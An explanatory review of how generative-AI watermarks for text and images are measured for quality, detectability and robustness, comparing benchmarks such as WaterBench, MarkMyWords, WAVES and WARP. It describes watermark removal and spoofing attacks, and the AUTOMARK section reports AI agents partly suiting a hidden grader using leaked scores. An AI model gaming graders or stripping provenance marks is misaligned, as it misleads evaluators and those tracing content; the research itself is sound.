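# Evaluating generative AI watermarks for quality, detectability and robustness

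## What makes a watermark good, and why do the goals conflict?

A watermark for generative AI is a signal that a provider places in the text, images, audio or video its model produces, so that a detector can later recognise the content. People should not notice the signal. The detector usually needs a key, a secret value that fixes the watermark's pattern. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists the main uses: tracing misinformation and tailored scams, checking whether a student wrote an essay, keeping machine-made text out of the training data for later models, and settling whether a particular model produced a harmful item. Software that looks for stylistic signs of machine authorship serves some of the same purposes, but it relies on differences between human and machine writing that shrink as models improve, whereas a watermark detector looks only for the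 provider's own signal.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. On 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to require providers to mark generated content in machine-readable form (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic published *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), in which the company says its new text watermark has no practical effect on quality. Testing such a claim requires agreed measures of quality, detection and how well the watermark survives editing.

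Those measures were a topic at the first Workshop on GenAI Watermarking (WMARK), held at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025. Under "Evaluation", the call for papers (ICLR, 2025) invited work on benchmarks, perceptual models (programs that estimate how noticeable a change is to people), quality metrics specific to watermarks, and "addressing bias in watermarking robustness". The call does not define the last phrase, but a natural reading is that a watermark may survive editing better in some languages or kinds of content than in others.

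According to *Highlights from the First ICLR 2025 Watermarking Workshop* (2025), the workshop received 61 submissions and accepted 51; two years earlier, the whole conference had drawn fewer than ten watermarking papers. In *Dos and Don'ts*, Barni (2025) of the University of Siena, who was publishing on watermarking long before generative AI, counted evaluation among the problems that earlier generations of researchers had left unsolved. He advised newcomers to use statistically grounded metrics rather than ad hoc ones, and not to confuse robustness with security.

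### How the signal gets in

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The kind of text watermark now in use changes how that token is drawn.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark based on a green list of tokens. Before each draw, the program uses a hash function to turn the preceding token and the secret key into a seed for a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a fixed amount, the bias, to the score of every green token and draws as usual. The split depends on the preceding token, so it changes from step to step. To check a text, the detector rebuilds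 the lists and counts how many tokens are green, which requires the key but not the model.

The bias matters more when the model has more choice over the next token. A bias of 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If two candidates are equally likely and only one is green, its chance rises from 50% to 88%. If a red token already has 99.9% of the probability, as "Mathematica" might after "Newton's *Principia*", the model still picks it more than 99% of the time.

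SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, uses a tournament instead to choose each token. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. Three pseudorandom functions, seeded by the key and the four preceding tokens, each give every token a score of 0 or 1. In the first round, the program pairs the candidates, and the token in each pair with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second function decides the next round and the third decides the final, whose winner becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them, and watermarked text should average higher than other text.

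With exactly two competitors per match, this procedure preserves the model's probabilities when averaged over the random seeds. Two different candidates in a pair are equally likely to win, so the winner behaves like one ordinary draw. Larger matches change the probabilities. Suppose two of three competitors are "grey" and the third is "overcast". Both copies of "grey" have the same score, so "grey" wins 7 times in 12 instead of the 8 in 12 that would match its share of the draws. Matches of that size give a stronger signal but reduce quality somewhat.

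Dathathri and colleagues extend the two-competitor guarantee from one token to one or more whole responses by adding a step that handles repeated contexts. Covering more responses can make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation. Their experiments use the version that covers a single response, in which several responses to the same prompt can be more alike than they would be without the watermark.

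For images, a provider can mark the finished picture or build the mark in during generation. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the first approach, which Google uses. One neural network makes small changes to the image, and a second learns to recognise them even after compression or cropping. Tree-Ring, an example of the second approach, hides a pattern of rings in the random noise from which a diffusion model builds the picture. Its detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise. Marking afterwards works with any generator and allows a direct before-and-after comparison, but it always alters the image. Marking during generation can preserve the quality of a single image, though it may reduce variety across many.

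### What the measures mean

Quality is how little the watermark changes the content's usefulness or appearance. Detectability is how reliably the detector finds the mark in unaltered content, and robustness is how reliably it does so after someone edits or attacks the content.

An experiment on quality covers only the prompts and metrics it tests, whereas a proof can cover every prompt. A result about single responses can also miss a fault that appears only across many. Zhao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an image watermark that makes a model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. Gowal and colleagues trust automatic metrics only for comparing versions of their image watermarking system, and rely on people to judge whether the watermark is visible. Team members see the marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and try to pick the marked one, with a target of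 40% to 60% correct. Outside raters see one picture at a time and report flaws. The team calls the watermark invisible if the rates of reported flaws do not differ significantly between marked and unmarked pictures, but this test can rule out only differences large enough to detect with that sample.

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked items it flags, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked items it flags. Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag those above a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers both rates. The threshold in use is called the operating point, and researchers usually state it as the FPR it allows.

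For the green list, the score is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens, and g the share of green tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unwatermarked text, so z expresses the surplus in standard deviations. Converting z into an FPR normally relies on the bell curve, an approximation which, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains, suits long texts.

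If g = 0.5 and a watermark makes 60% of tokens green, the surplus is 0.1T and the standard deviation is 0.5√T, so z = 0.2√T. Four times as much text therefore doubles the score. The table shows the results at four operating points. The last column assumes that each token is green independently of the others.

| FPR | Threshold for z | Length at which the average text crosses it | False alarms per million human-written texts | TPR at 200 tokens |
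|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.05 | 106 tokens | 20,000 | 79% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 136 tokens | 10,000 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 239 tokens | 1,000 | 39% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 565 tokens | 1 | 2% |

The watermark is the same in every row, but a researcher could report that it catches most short texts by citing the first row, or that it misses nearly all of them by citing the last. The third column gives the length at which the average watermarked text crosses the threshold, and about half of watermarked texts of that length still fall below it. Catching 95% of them at an FPR of 1% takes about 390 tokens.

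Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, which summarises how well a detector separates two groups over all thresholds; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gowal and colleagues found it too insensitive for their purposes. A deployed detector has to work at an FPR far below 1%, and AUROC mostly reflects performance at FPRs that no provider would accept. They also object to choosing a new threshold for each kind of edit, since a real detector has to use a single threshold for all edits.

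Zhao and colleagues define the FPR for any fixed piece of content, as the probability over random keys that the detector wrongly flags it. A low rate measured on news articles is a weaker finding, because the detector might still flag some other kind of writing far more often. Repetition is a known cause of false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name scores a green token every time, and the formula treats these as independent evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once.

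### Where the goals pull apart

The simplest way to make a watermark easier to detect is to strengthen the bias. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, to generate about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens at each of several settings. With half the vocabulary green and a threshold of z = 4, which allows about 30 false alarms per million texts, the detector caught 76.7% of passages at a bias of 1, 98.4% at a bias of 2 and 99.6% at a bias of 5. Raising the threshold to z = 5 cut detection at a bias of 1 to 50.4% but barely changed it at the two higher biases, so the choice of threshold matters most for weak watermarks.

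A stronger bias raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model and a common, easily computed stand-in for quality. But when the program used beam search, comparing eight candidate continuations as it wrote, it reached high detection scores with very little increase in perplexity. It is therefore hard to rank two methods on detection or quality alone unless the other is held equal.

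A provider has less control over entropy, which is how much real choice the model has at the next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens that rises with entropy. With half the vocabulary green and a bias of about 0.7, which doubles the weight of each green token, the bound is ⅔TS, where T is the number of tokens and S is the text's average "spike entropy". Spike entropy is the sum over the vocabulary of p/(1 + p/3), where p is each token's probability. It equals 0.75 when the model is certain of the next token and approaches 1 when the model has very many equally good options. The guaranteed expected share of green tokens therefore runs from 50%, the share expected by chance, to 67%. The 60% in the worked example corresponds to S = 0.9.

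The experiments matched the theory. Most of the passages that the detector missed had low entropy, often because the model was repeating memorised text or filling in a template. At a bias of 2, the detector missed none of the three quarters of passages with the highest entropy.

The same method therefore gives different results on different subject matter. *WaterMod* (2025) measured lower entropy in mathematical reasoning and code than in ordinary prose, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) concludes that code will usually carry a weaker watermark than stories. Compensating with a larger bias is risky in code because, as *CATMark* (2025) points out, overriding a confident prediction can stop a program from working. The choice of model matters too. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback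 can reduce entropy further. Detection rates measured on a small model from 2022 may well overstate how detectable the same watermark would be in text from a current model.

The problem is worse when the model chooses only a few words, as in a one-line answer or a proofreading job that changes little of the text.

Editing weakens the watermark signal. Suppose someone who does not know the key replaces a random fifth of the tokens in the 60% green text. A position keeps its bias only if its own token and the preceding one, which seeded its list, both survive. This happens at 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of positions. The surplus of green tokens falls from 10 percentage points to 6.4, so the average text needs about 330 tokens to cross the 1% threshold, up from 136. To keep detection at 136 tokens, the provider would have to start with almost 66% green, which requires a stronger bias and increases the risk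 to quality.

But seeding the list from a single preceding token makes the rule hard to keep secret, because an attacker can work out much of it by recording which tokens tend to follow which. Seeding from several preceding tokens makes that far harder, but each edit then spoils more positions. With four, only about a third of positions survive the same edit, and the average text needs about 1,260 tokens to be detected. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three for the basic method.

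Image watermarks involve the same conflict. Gowal and colleagues train their system to minimise detection errors after random edits while keeping the visible change below a set limit. Raising the limit makes the watermark more robust but easier to see. A multi-bit watermark, which carries a short message as well as signalling its presence, adds to the difficulty because more bits have to share the same small change. Plain logos, black-and-white photographs and smooth gradients are especially hard to mark invisibly. Leaving such images unmarked improves the average trade-off considerably, so a watermark will look better on a benchmark that omits them.

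Robustness also has to be defined for a particular class of changes, as Zhao and colleagues do, because no detector with a low FPR can withstand an attacker who discards the text and writes an unrelated one. Even an attacker who must preserve quality can sometimes succeed. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that an attacker can efficiently remove any watermark without lowering quality if they can judge the quality of outputs and can make random changes that often preserve quality and eventually lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

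## How are text watermarks benchmarked, and why do the results disagree?

Detectability and text quality trade off, so a benchmark has to hold one fixed while it compares methods on the other. The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 made different choices. Two of them tested the same kind of watermark on the same model, Llama 2 7B-chat, but one found severe damage to quality and the other found almost none.

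### The first generation

*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared watermarks at the same detection rate. It adjusted each watermark's bias and green-list size until the detector caught a chosen share of watermarked texts, either 95% or 70%, averaged over the whole benchmark. It then measured quality on nine tasks. On eight, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer. The ninth was a set of 805 open-ended instructions, on which GPT-4 acted as an LLM judge (a language model that grades texts in place of people) and chose between the model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model.

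All four watermarks tested were variants of the green list. They lowered Llama 2's average score by 60% to 68% at the 95% setting and by 31% to 49% at the 70% setting. On the open-ended instructions, GPT-4 preferred unwatermarked Llama 2 to its rival 54.7% of the time, but at the 95% setting it preferred the watermarked versions at most 1.1% of the time. The four watermarks ranked in the same order on Llama 2 at both settings. However, the worst watermark at 70% scored higher than the best at 95% (14.5 versus 11.2), so a researcher who tuned methods to different strengths could make almost any of them win.

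Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues held quality fixed instead in *MARKMYWORDS* (2023, presented at a conference in 2025). They tested more than 1,200 combinations of method and settings, kept those that barely lowered quality, and compared how many tokens the detector needed.

Leyi Pan and colleagues released MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit, in 2024. It implements different watermarks in a common code base and tests each one at whatever settings the user supplies.

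### What MarkMyWords measures

The main test in MarkMyWords uses 296 texts of up to 1,024 tokens: 100 book reports, 96 short stories and 100 fake news articles. Piet and colleagues chose these tasks because they produce long texts and resemble ways people might misuse a model. A small model, Llama 3 8B, rates each text for qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and the average rating is the quality score.

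For detection, they find the shortest opening stretch of each text that the detector flags at p = 0.02, an FPR of 2%, and report the median length, so half of the texts need more. The reported length is also somewhat too low, because checking a text at every length gives it many chances to cross the threshold, and an unwatermarked text would have the same chances.

To measure resistance to tampering, the benchmark applies eight basic kinds of edit, including swapped words, synonyms, typing errors and translation into another language and back. It plots the quality that remains after each edit against the share of texts still detected, and summarises the most effective edits in a single score, R. R is 0 if someone can remove the watermark without reducing quality, and 1 if no edit works better than replacing some of the texts with blanks.

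The aggregate metric combines quality, the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark, and R. On a training set, Piet and colleagues look for the settings that need the fewest tokens while losing at most 1% of quality and keeping R above 0.2. They then measure those settings again with new keys and random seeds, so that the result does not depend on a lucky choice of key.

The green list performed best on Llama 2 at temperatures up to 0.7, where detection took a median of 50 to 60 tokens. (Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.) At temperature 1, Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner's method did slightly better. It gives every token a keyed random number and picks the token with the best combination of that number and its probability, which preserves the model's probabilities on average. On Mistral 7B, detection took 75 tokens or fewer at every temperature.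 Piet and colleagues concluded that the green list was practical enough to deploy for ordinary prose.

The settings that had worked for prose worked less well for code. The share of programming tests that Llama 3 8B passed fell from 17.5% to 11% with the green list and 11.5% with Aaronson's scheme, and the detectors found only 40% and 58% of the watermarked programs, respectively. On multiple-choice questions, the green list caused Llama 2 to make 5% to 10% more mistakes.

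Paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 was the most damaging attack. It removed half of the best scheme's watermarks according to the paper's introduction, but 60% or more according to its detailed results. Translation into Russian and back removed fewer than 20% at all but one temperature. Piet and colleagues leave paraphrasing out of R, arguing that it requires a capable model that may itself add a watermark. They also leave out spoofing (making other text falsely carry the watermark), attacks through the prompt, and attackers who query the detector and adapt. They reason that a student who cheats to save time is unlikely to make that much effort, and they accept that R overstates robustness against anyone who would.

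### Why the two benchmarks disagree

| | WaterBench | MarkMyWords |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Average TPR of 95% or 70% | Quality loss of at most 1%, R above 0.2 |
| Compared | Quality | Median tokens needed for detection |
| Detection threshold | z = 4, about 30 false alarms per million | p = 0.02, about 20,000 per million |
| Texts | Nine tasks, three with reference answers of one to three words on average | Three tasks, up to 1,024 tokens each |
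| Main LLM judge | GPT-4, choosing between two answers | Llama 3 8B, rating one text at a time |
| Result for Llama 2 | Quality falls by 60% to 68% at a TPR of 95% | 50 to 60 tokens at temperatures up to 0.7 |

Piet and colleagues object that WaterBench covers only one class of watermark, doesn't test whether watermarks survive edits, and selects settings strong enough to mark answers of under ten tokens, which they think can't be done without ruining the text. WaterBench's own figures support the last point. At the setting with a 70% average detection rate, the detector caught at least 99.5% of long answers to short questions but no more than 12% of short factual answers. Raising the average to 95% therefore mostly meant catching more of the short answers. With the basic green-list watermark, the stronger setting cut the quality score of the long answers from 19.4 to 9.9 without improving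 their detection.

The z-score formula explains why the loss in quality is so large. With half the vocabulary green, an answer needs at least 16 tokens to reach z = 4, even if all of them are green. With only a tenth green, two green tokens are enough, but the model has to avoid nine tenths of its vocabulary.

The different detection thresholds explain more of the gap. By the same arithmetic, a watermark that takes 60 tokens to detect at p = 0.02 takes about 230 at z = 4. The judging method probably matters too, since a small difference in quality can greatly change how often judges prefer one answer over another while barely changing the average rating.

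Still, short answers are a real use of language models, and MarkMyWords has no better solution for them. Its detectors could not find watermarks in short summaries or multiple-choice answers. In both benchmarks, strong watermarks also damaged answers that have to be exactly right. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much weight they give such answers.

MarkLLM is a toolkit designed to make watermarks easy to run. It has been criticized for testing each watermark at only one user-supplied setting, when a fair ranking requires a search over many. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking made by running MarkLLM once per method, but it is a weaker criticism of the toolkit itself, because users can run it at as many settings as they need. Later researchers have used it as a toolkit, taking its code or its edits and adding their own thresholds and quality measures.

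### Which measure of quality?

Most early papers on text watermarks measured quality by perplexity. Piet and colleagues tried it and rejected it because it favours repetitive text, since a model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has just appeared. Tu and colleagues rejected it because it does not match what people prefer. They used GPT-4 as a judge instead and checked it against three people, who each compared 500 pairs of answers. GPT-4's agreement with each person was above 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence for Llama 3, the judge in Piet and colleagues' benchmark, MarkMyWords, is less direct. They found that ratings by its predecessor, Llama 2, closely tracked those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

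Perplexity has since returned in a more careful form. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, treat a watermark as the solution to an optimisation problem. At each step, the key gives every token u a score g(u), and the watermark replaces the model's probabilities p with new ones, q, so as to

maximise Σ q(u) g(u), subject to D(q, p) ≤ ε

where D measures how far q departs from p, and ε is the largest departure allowed. Different choices of D produce different watermarks. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the solution is exactly the green list. Limiting that divergence only on average over random scores gives Aaronson's scheme, and a third measure gives one round of SynthID-Text's tournament. Limiting the average rise in perplexity gives a new scheme, which always picks the token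 with the highest value of g(u) + λ log p(u), with λ set to respect the limit.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the green list was easiest to detect at a given Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the new scheme was easiest to detect at a given perplexity. A benchmark's ranking therefore depends partly on which of these measures it uses.

That would make the new scheme's lead on perplexity unimpressive by itself, so Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the comparison using accuracy on two sets of coding problems and one of school mathematics instead of perplexity, and the new scheme still led. But when they generated 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, the schemes with the best perplexity at equal detection also produced the least varied replies. With a fixed key and prompt, Aaronson's scheme gives the same reply every time.

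The two studies also rank the older methods differently. At temperature 0.7, the green list beat Aaronson's scheme in MarkMyWords, but here Aaronson's scheme had better perplexity at equal detection. The models and implementations differ too, so the change of metric may not fully explain the disagreement.

In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested the new scheme and four others on medical questions. Three of the new scheme's four designers co-wrote the paper, which makes the unflattering result more credible. For their detailed checks, the researchers aimed for the weakest setting of each watermark that allowed at least 99% of watermarked texts to be detected at an FPR of 1%. They had Gemini 3 Flash look for invented medical entities, misapplied real terms, misspellings, and reasoning that did not support the answer.

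Watermarking mostly preserved accuracy but often introduced faults into the reasoning. Under a strong version of SynthID-Text, the accuracy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell by only 3.2 percentage points, while the share of responses that reached the right answer with at least one fault rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Watermarked models wrote "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels, and "Pentaprazole" instead of the drug pantoprazole. A judge scoring overall helpfulness and detail could easily miss one such error in a fluent paragraph.

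A physician who did not know which texts were watermarked checked 650 cases. Agreement between the physician and the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for invented entities but only 0.42 for misapplied terms. It was even lower for some rarer faults, including misspellings, so for those Rieff and colleagues rely on the difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

The ranking of the schemes depended on the type of fault and the model. The perplexity-based scheme caused the most misspellings, about 70 extra per 100 responses from Phi-4, against 2 for the green list, but SynthID-Text caused more invented entities. On the medical model UltraMedical-70B, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.2% with the green list and to 70.0% with the perplexity-based scheme. On OpenBioLLM-70B, another medical model, the green list did worse, with 54.9% accuracy against 67.5% for the perplexity-based scheme.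 Perplexity was a poor guide to harm, since it rose clearly for one model that lost no accuracy and only moderately for UltraMedical-70B.

The results also depended on the detection target. On Phi-4, SynthID-Text did no visible harm until it caught more than about 84% of texts, after which confident errors rose steeply, whereas the green list's damage grew gradually as detection improved. SynthID-Text therefore looks better at a modest target and worse at 99%. A fifth method, DipMark, seemed the least harmful, but Rieff and colleagues tested it only at a setting that caught between 25% and 95% of texts, depending on the model, so the comparison is biased in its favor.

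For models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer, a benchmark also has to specify which part is watermarked. Applying a strong green-list bias to both the reasoning and the answer cut the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 27B from 94.6% to 77.1%. Applying the same bias to the final answer alone left accuracy at 94.1%, and the detector still found the watermark in 98.8% of answers.

Some changes of metric leave the rankings unchanged. MarkMyWords ranked the schemes in the same order when it replaced the judge with MAUVE, a statistical measure of the distance between watermarked and ordinary text. The perplexity-based scheme also kept its lead on code and mathematics. Neither check would have predicted the medical results.

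### False alarms and ruined texts

Detection metrics can mislead in a similar way. Papers on multi-bit watermarks usually report bit accuracy, the share of message bits the decoder recovers correctly. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2026) points out that researchers measure it only on text known to contain a message. A typical decoder will extract bits from any text, including human-written text, so bit accuracy does not measure how often the decoder reports a message in text that contains none.

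Their alternative is bit accuracy at a fixed false positive rate, which counts a bit only if it is correct and statistically significant. In their own scheme, every token votes on every bit. With 200 tokens, a bit needs 101 votes for the right value to count under ordinary bit accuracy, but 119 to be significant at 1%. The 1% applies to each bit separately, so if the bits are independent, an unwatermarked text has about a 27% chance of producing at least one significant bit in a 32-bit message. A provider therefore still needs a separate test of whether the text carries a message.

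The change of metric reversed the ranking of Gloaguen and colleagues' own two variants. One variant tracks the message during generation and concentrates on bits that are not yet decoding correctly. It recovered more complete messages but scored lower on the new metric, because it does less to make correct bits more certain. Robustness was poor for every method. Almost no complete message survived even mild editing, so the researchers used ordinary bit accuracy for these tests. The best bit accuracy was 71% after 10% of the words were deleted and 51% after paraphrasing, where guessing gives 50%.

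Measures of attack success have the opposite weakness, since an attack can remove a watermark by ruining the text. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the detector no longer flags the text and Prometheus, an automated judge, gives it at least a minimum quality score. They ran five removal attacks against six watermarks, using code partly based on MarkLLM's. On prompts from web pages, an attack that rewrites selected passages removed the most watermarks on average. With the quality requirement included, ordinary paraphrasing by a language model was the most successful attack at all three minimum scores they tried.

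The size of the effect depends on the model. For the green list on Mistral 7B, selective rewriting removed 89% of detected watermarks and paraphrasing removed 82%, but with the quality constraint, the rates were 44% and 78%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, selective rewriting stayed slightly ahead with the constraint, at 74% to 72%.

The two rates are not directly comparable because the removal rate is a share of the texts the detector had flagged, while the stricter rate is a share of all texts. On Mistral, this difference explains only a few percentage points of the fall from 89% to 44%. The judge is a larger source of doubt because Li and colleagues did not check its scores against independent human ratings. A faithful paraphrase can also fail the quality test because the original text was poor.

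MarkSec also covers spoofing, which MarkMyWords left out. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries that one method produced against the green-list watermark, but only 47% to 64% also met the quality requirement.

### Watermarks designed by AI agents

Any fixed benchmark gives designers a reason to tune their methods to it, and AI agents can do so quickly. In *AUTOMARK*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) asked agents running on GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to invent watermarks that beat existing ones. The agents could test ideas on a public configuration but were scored on a private one. They submitted 52 schemes, at a total cost of about $930.

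An agent could raise its detection score by designing a detector that flags more human-written text, so every submission first had to pass checks on false positives. In one check that is stricter than usual, Gloaguen and colleagues require that, for any given body of text, no more than 5% of keys exceed the stated false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a detector uses its key to divide the vocabulary into 100 classes and flags any text whose last token falls in the first class. Its FPR averaged over random keys is 1%, but a provider whose key puts the full stop in that class will flag most human writing. The configurations of Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text that they used as baselines failed this check. The GPT-6 Astra agents chose to prove mathematically that their schemes passed it. Replacing the proof with an empirical test raised their best schemes' detection after paraphrasing by 13 to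 15 percentage points.

The private scores were not completely hidden, because each result was added to the environment, where the next agent could read it. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore ran a final test on two of the agents' schemes, using different prompts, a different paraphrasing model and an additional model to generate text. On English replies from Llama 3.1 8B, at a false positive rate of 1%, a scheme named ConcordMark detected 82% of watermarked texts after paraphrasing, compared with 71% for the best baseline. On Qwen 3.8 27B, which was not used in the private scoring, the rates were 83% and 70%. These results used a detector that runs the language model itself. With a detector that needs less compute, ConcordMark's lead shrank to four percentage points on both models.

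The second scheme, RotationFirst, kept replies much more varied than any baseline, but its detection generalized less well. On English text from Qwen, it detected 86% of unedited texts and 57% of paraphrased ones, compared with 97% and 70% for the best baselines.

The agents had therefore found real improvements, at least in the properties the grader measured, as well as ways to suit the grader. The grader did not measure resistance to spoofing, and it judged quality by perplexity and variety, which would not reveal an error such as a misnamed drug. Gloaguen and colleagues did not run agents against a public test alone for comparison, so we don't know how much overfitting the hidden grading prevented.

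## How are image watermarks benchmarked, and how far do the results hold?

As with text watermarks, an attack on an image watermark matters little if it ruins the content. Designers of image watermarks used to choose their own edits and metrics, and seldom measured how detection and image quality fell as an edit got stronger. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) was the first large benchmark to do so.

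### How WAVES works

An and colleagues chose three watermarks that had proved hard to remove in earlier tests. Each adds its signal at a different point. StegaStamp uses a neural network to add a message to a finished picture, and its designers trained it to survive being printed and photographed. Stable Signature alters the decoder, the last stage of an image generator, so that every picture it produces is marked. Tree-Ring puts its signal in the noise that the generator starts from.

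The prompts and the unwatermarked comparison images come from three collections of 5,000 images each: photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, pictures made with Stable Diffusion, and pictures made with DALL·E 3. Of the 26 attacks, twelve are distortions such as compression, cropping, rotation and blur. Six are regeneration attacks, in which another generative model rebuilds the picture. The remaining eight are adversarial attacks, which make small changes calculated to mislead the detector.

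The benchmark runs most attacks at several strengths. At each strength it records the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% and eight measures of quality. Three compare the attacked picture with the original pixel by pixel, two compare whole collections of pictures, one estimates how different two pictures look to a person, one rates a picture's appeal, and one rates its visible flaws. An and colleagues combine the eight into one score and plot it against the TPR, which gives each attack a curve. A strong attack's curve drops while the loss of quality is still small. They rank attacks by the quality lost when the TPR falls to 95%, and break ties by the loss at 70%.

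The table gives the average TPR for some of the attacks, taken over all strengths and all three collections. The last column is the average loss on the combined quality score, where higher means more damage.

| Attack | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | StegaStamp | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 79% | 93% | 99.8% | 0.3 |
| Rotation by 9° to 45° | 59% | 38% | 36% | 0.6 |
| Blur | 0% | 56% | 41% | 1.2 |
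| Regeneration, once | 0.1% | 61% | 94% | 0.3 |
| Regeneration, four times | 0% | 44% | 91% | 0.5 |
| Adversarial, attacker knows part of the generator | 99.8% | 45% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, attacker has only watermarked images | 99.9% | 49% | 100% | 0.1 |

StegaStamp was the most robust overall and Stable Signature the least. Regeneration removed Stable Signature almost completely because it rebuilds the image with a different decoder, which does not add the watermark signal. Adversarial attacks worked only on Tree-Ring, where changes too small to see can disrupt the detector's estimate of the starting noise.

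Identifying the user who made an image is harder than detecting the watermark. After one regeneration, Tree-Ring's average detection rate was 61%, but with a million possible users, the detector identified the correct user only 26% of the time.

An and colleagues also conclude that all three watermarks are relatively robust to distortions, which is hard to reconcile with the rows for rotation and blur. Their summary averages these with distortions that did almost no harm, such as brightness changes. It also leaves out any attack strength whose quality loss exceeds 0.8 on the combined score. This excludes much of the blurring, so how robust a watermark appears depends partly on the quality score.

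### The combined quality score

To put the eight metrics on one scale, An and colleagues pool all the attacked images. For each metric, they set the 10% quantile (the value that the least damaged tenth of images do not exceed) to 0.1 and the 90% quantile to 0.9. They then average the metrics within four groups and average the groups. If the scaling is linear, a degradation of x on one metric scores

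0.1 + 0.8 × (x − q₁₀) / (q₉₀ − q₁₀)

where q₁₀ and q₉₀ are the two quantiles. Suppose an attack causes a degradation of 30, and the quantiles are 10 and 50. It scores 0.5. If someone adds much harsher attacks to the pool and the upper quantile rises to 90, the same attack on the same pictures scores 0.3.

Rankings can change too, because harsher attacks may raise one metric's upper quantile more than another's. Suppose attack A scores 40 and 10 on two degradation metrics, and attack B scores 20 and 34. If both metrics have lower and upper quantiles of 10 and 50, A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.44, so A appears gentler. If only the second metric's upper quantile rises to 90, A stays at 0.40 but B falls to 0.32.

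Such reversals are probably uncommon, since An and colleagues found that the eight metrics ranked attacks on Tree-Ring in much the same order. Researchers who add an attack can also avoid the problem by keeping the original quantiles. Recalculating the quantiles would make their scores incomparable with the published ones.

A second weakness would remain even with fixed quantiles. A rotated photograph looks undamaged to most people, but its pixels no longer line up with the original's, so WAVES gives rotation about twice the quality loss of a single regeneration. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict with different metrics in *WARP*, a larger benchmark. Rotation did badly on a metric that compares the picture with the original, but barely changed the scores from two programs that rate a picture without the original. Both programs gave some of their highest scores to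 pictures that a modern generator had completely rebuilt. Whether an attack counts as damaging therefore depends on whether the attacker needs to keep this particular picture or only a good-looking one like it.

### Attacks since WAVES

A fixed list of attacks does not cover the new ones people will invent when they have a reason to. In *Erasing the Invisible* (2024), a NeurIPS competition "inspired by the WAVES benchmark", teams tried to remove watermarks while preserving image quality. The two tracks differed in how much the teams knew about the watermarks. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding et al., 2025) reports that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average, with high visual quality. Because that figure describes only the top teams, it shows what skilled attackers can achieve, not how often watermarks fail in ordinary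 use.

Watermarks may also have to survive AI editing by people who aren't trying to remove them. W-Bench, which Shilin Lu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, covers this case. According to Abud and colleagues, it tests 11 watermarks against 13 attacks, which include distortion, regeneration, edits to all or part of an image, and turning a still image into a video. Lu and colleagues introduced their own watermark, VINE, in the same paper, so independent tests of VINE are especially useful.

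In WARP, a much larger benchmark, Abud and colleagues ran 34 attacks on 32 watermarks. Twenty-six of the watermarks are added to finished images and six during generation. They used 1,000 images from each of two collections and report the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate used in WAVES.

None of the 32 watermarks survived every test, which supports the finding in WAVES that each method has its own weak points. Among watermarks added to finished pictures, StegaStamp was again the most robust, along with the newer Robust-Wide, but it still did the most visible damage. Several newer methods, including PixelSeal and InvisMark, offered a better balance between robustness and visibility.

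Most modern methods tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops, but a 30° rotation defeated many of them. Most of the methods that survived the rotation had a component designed to realign the image before decoding.

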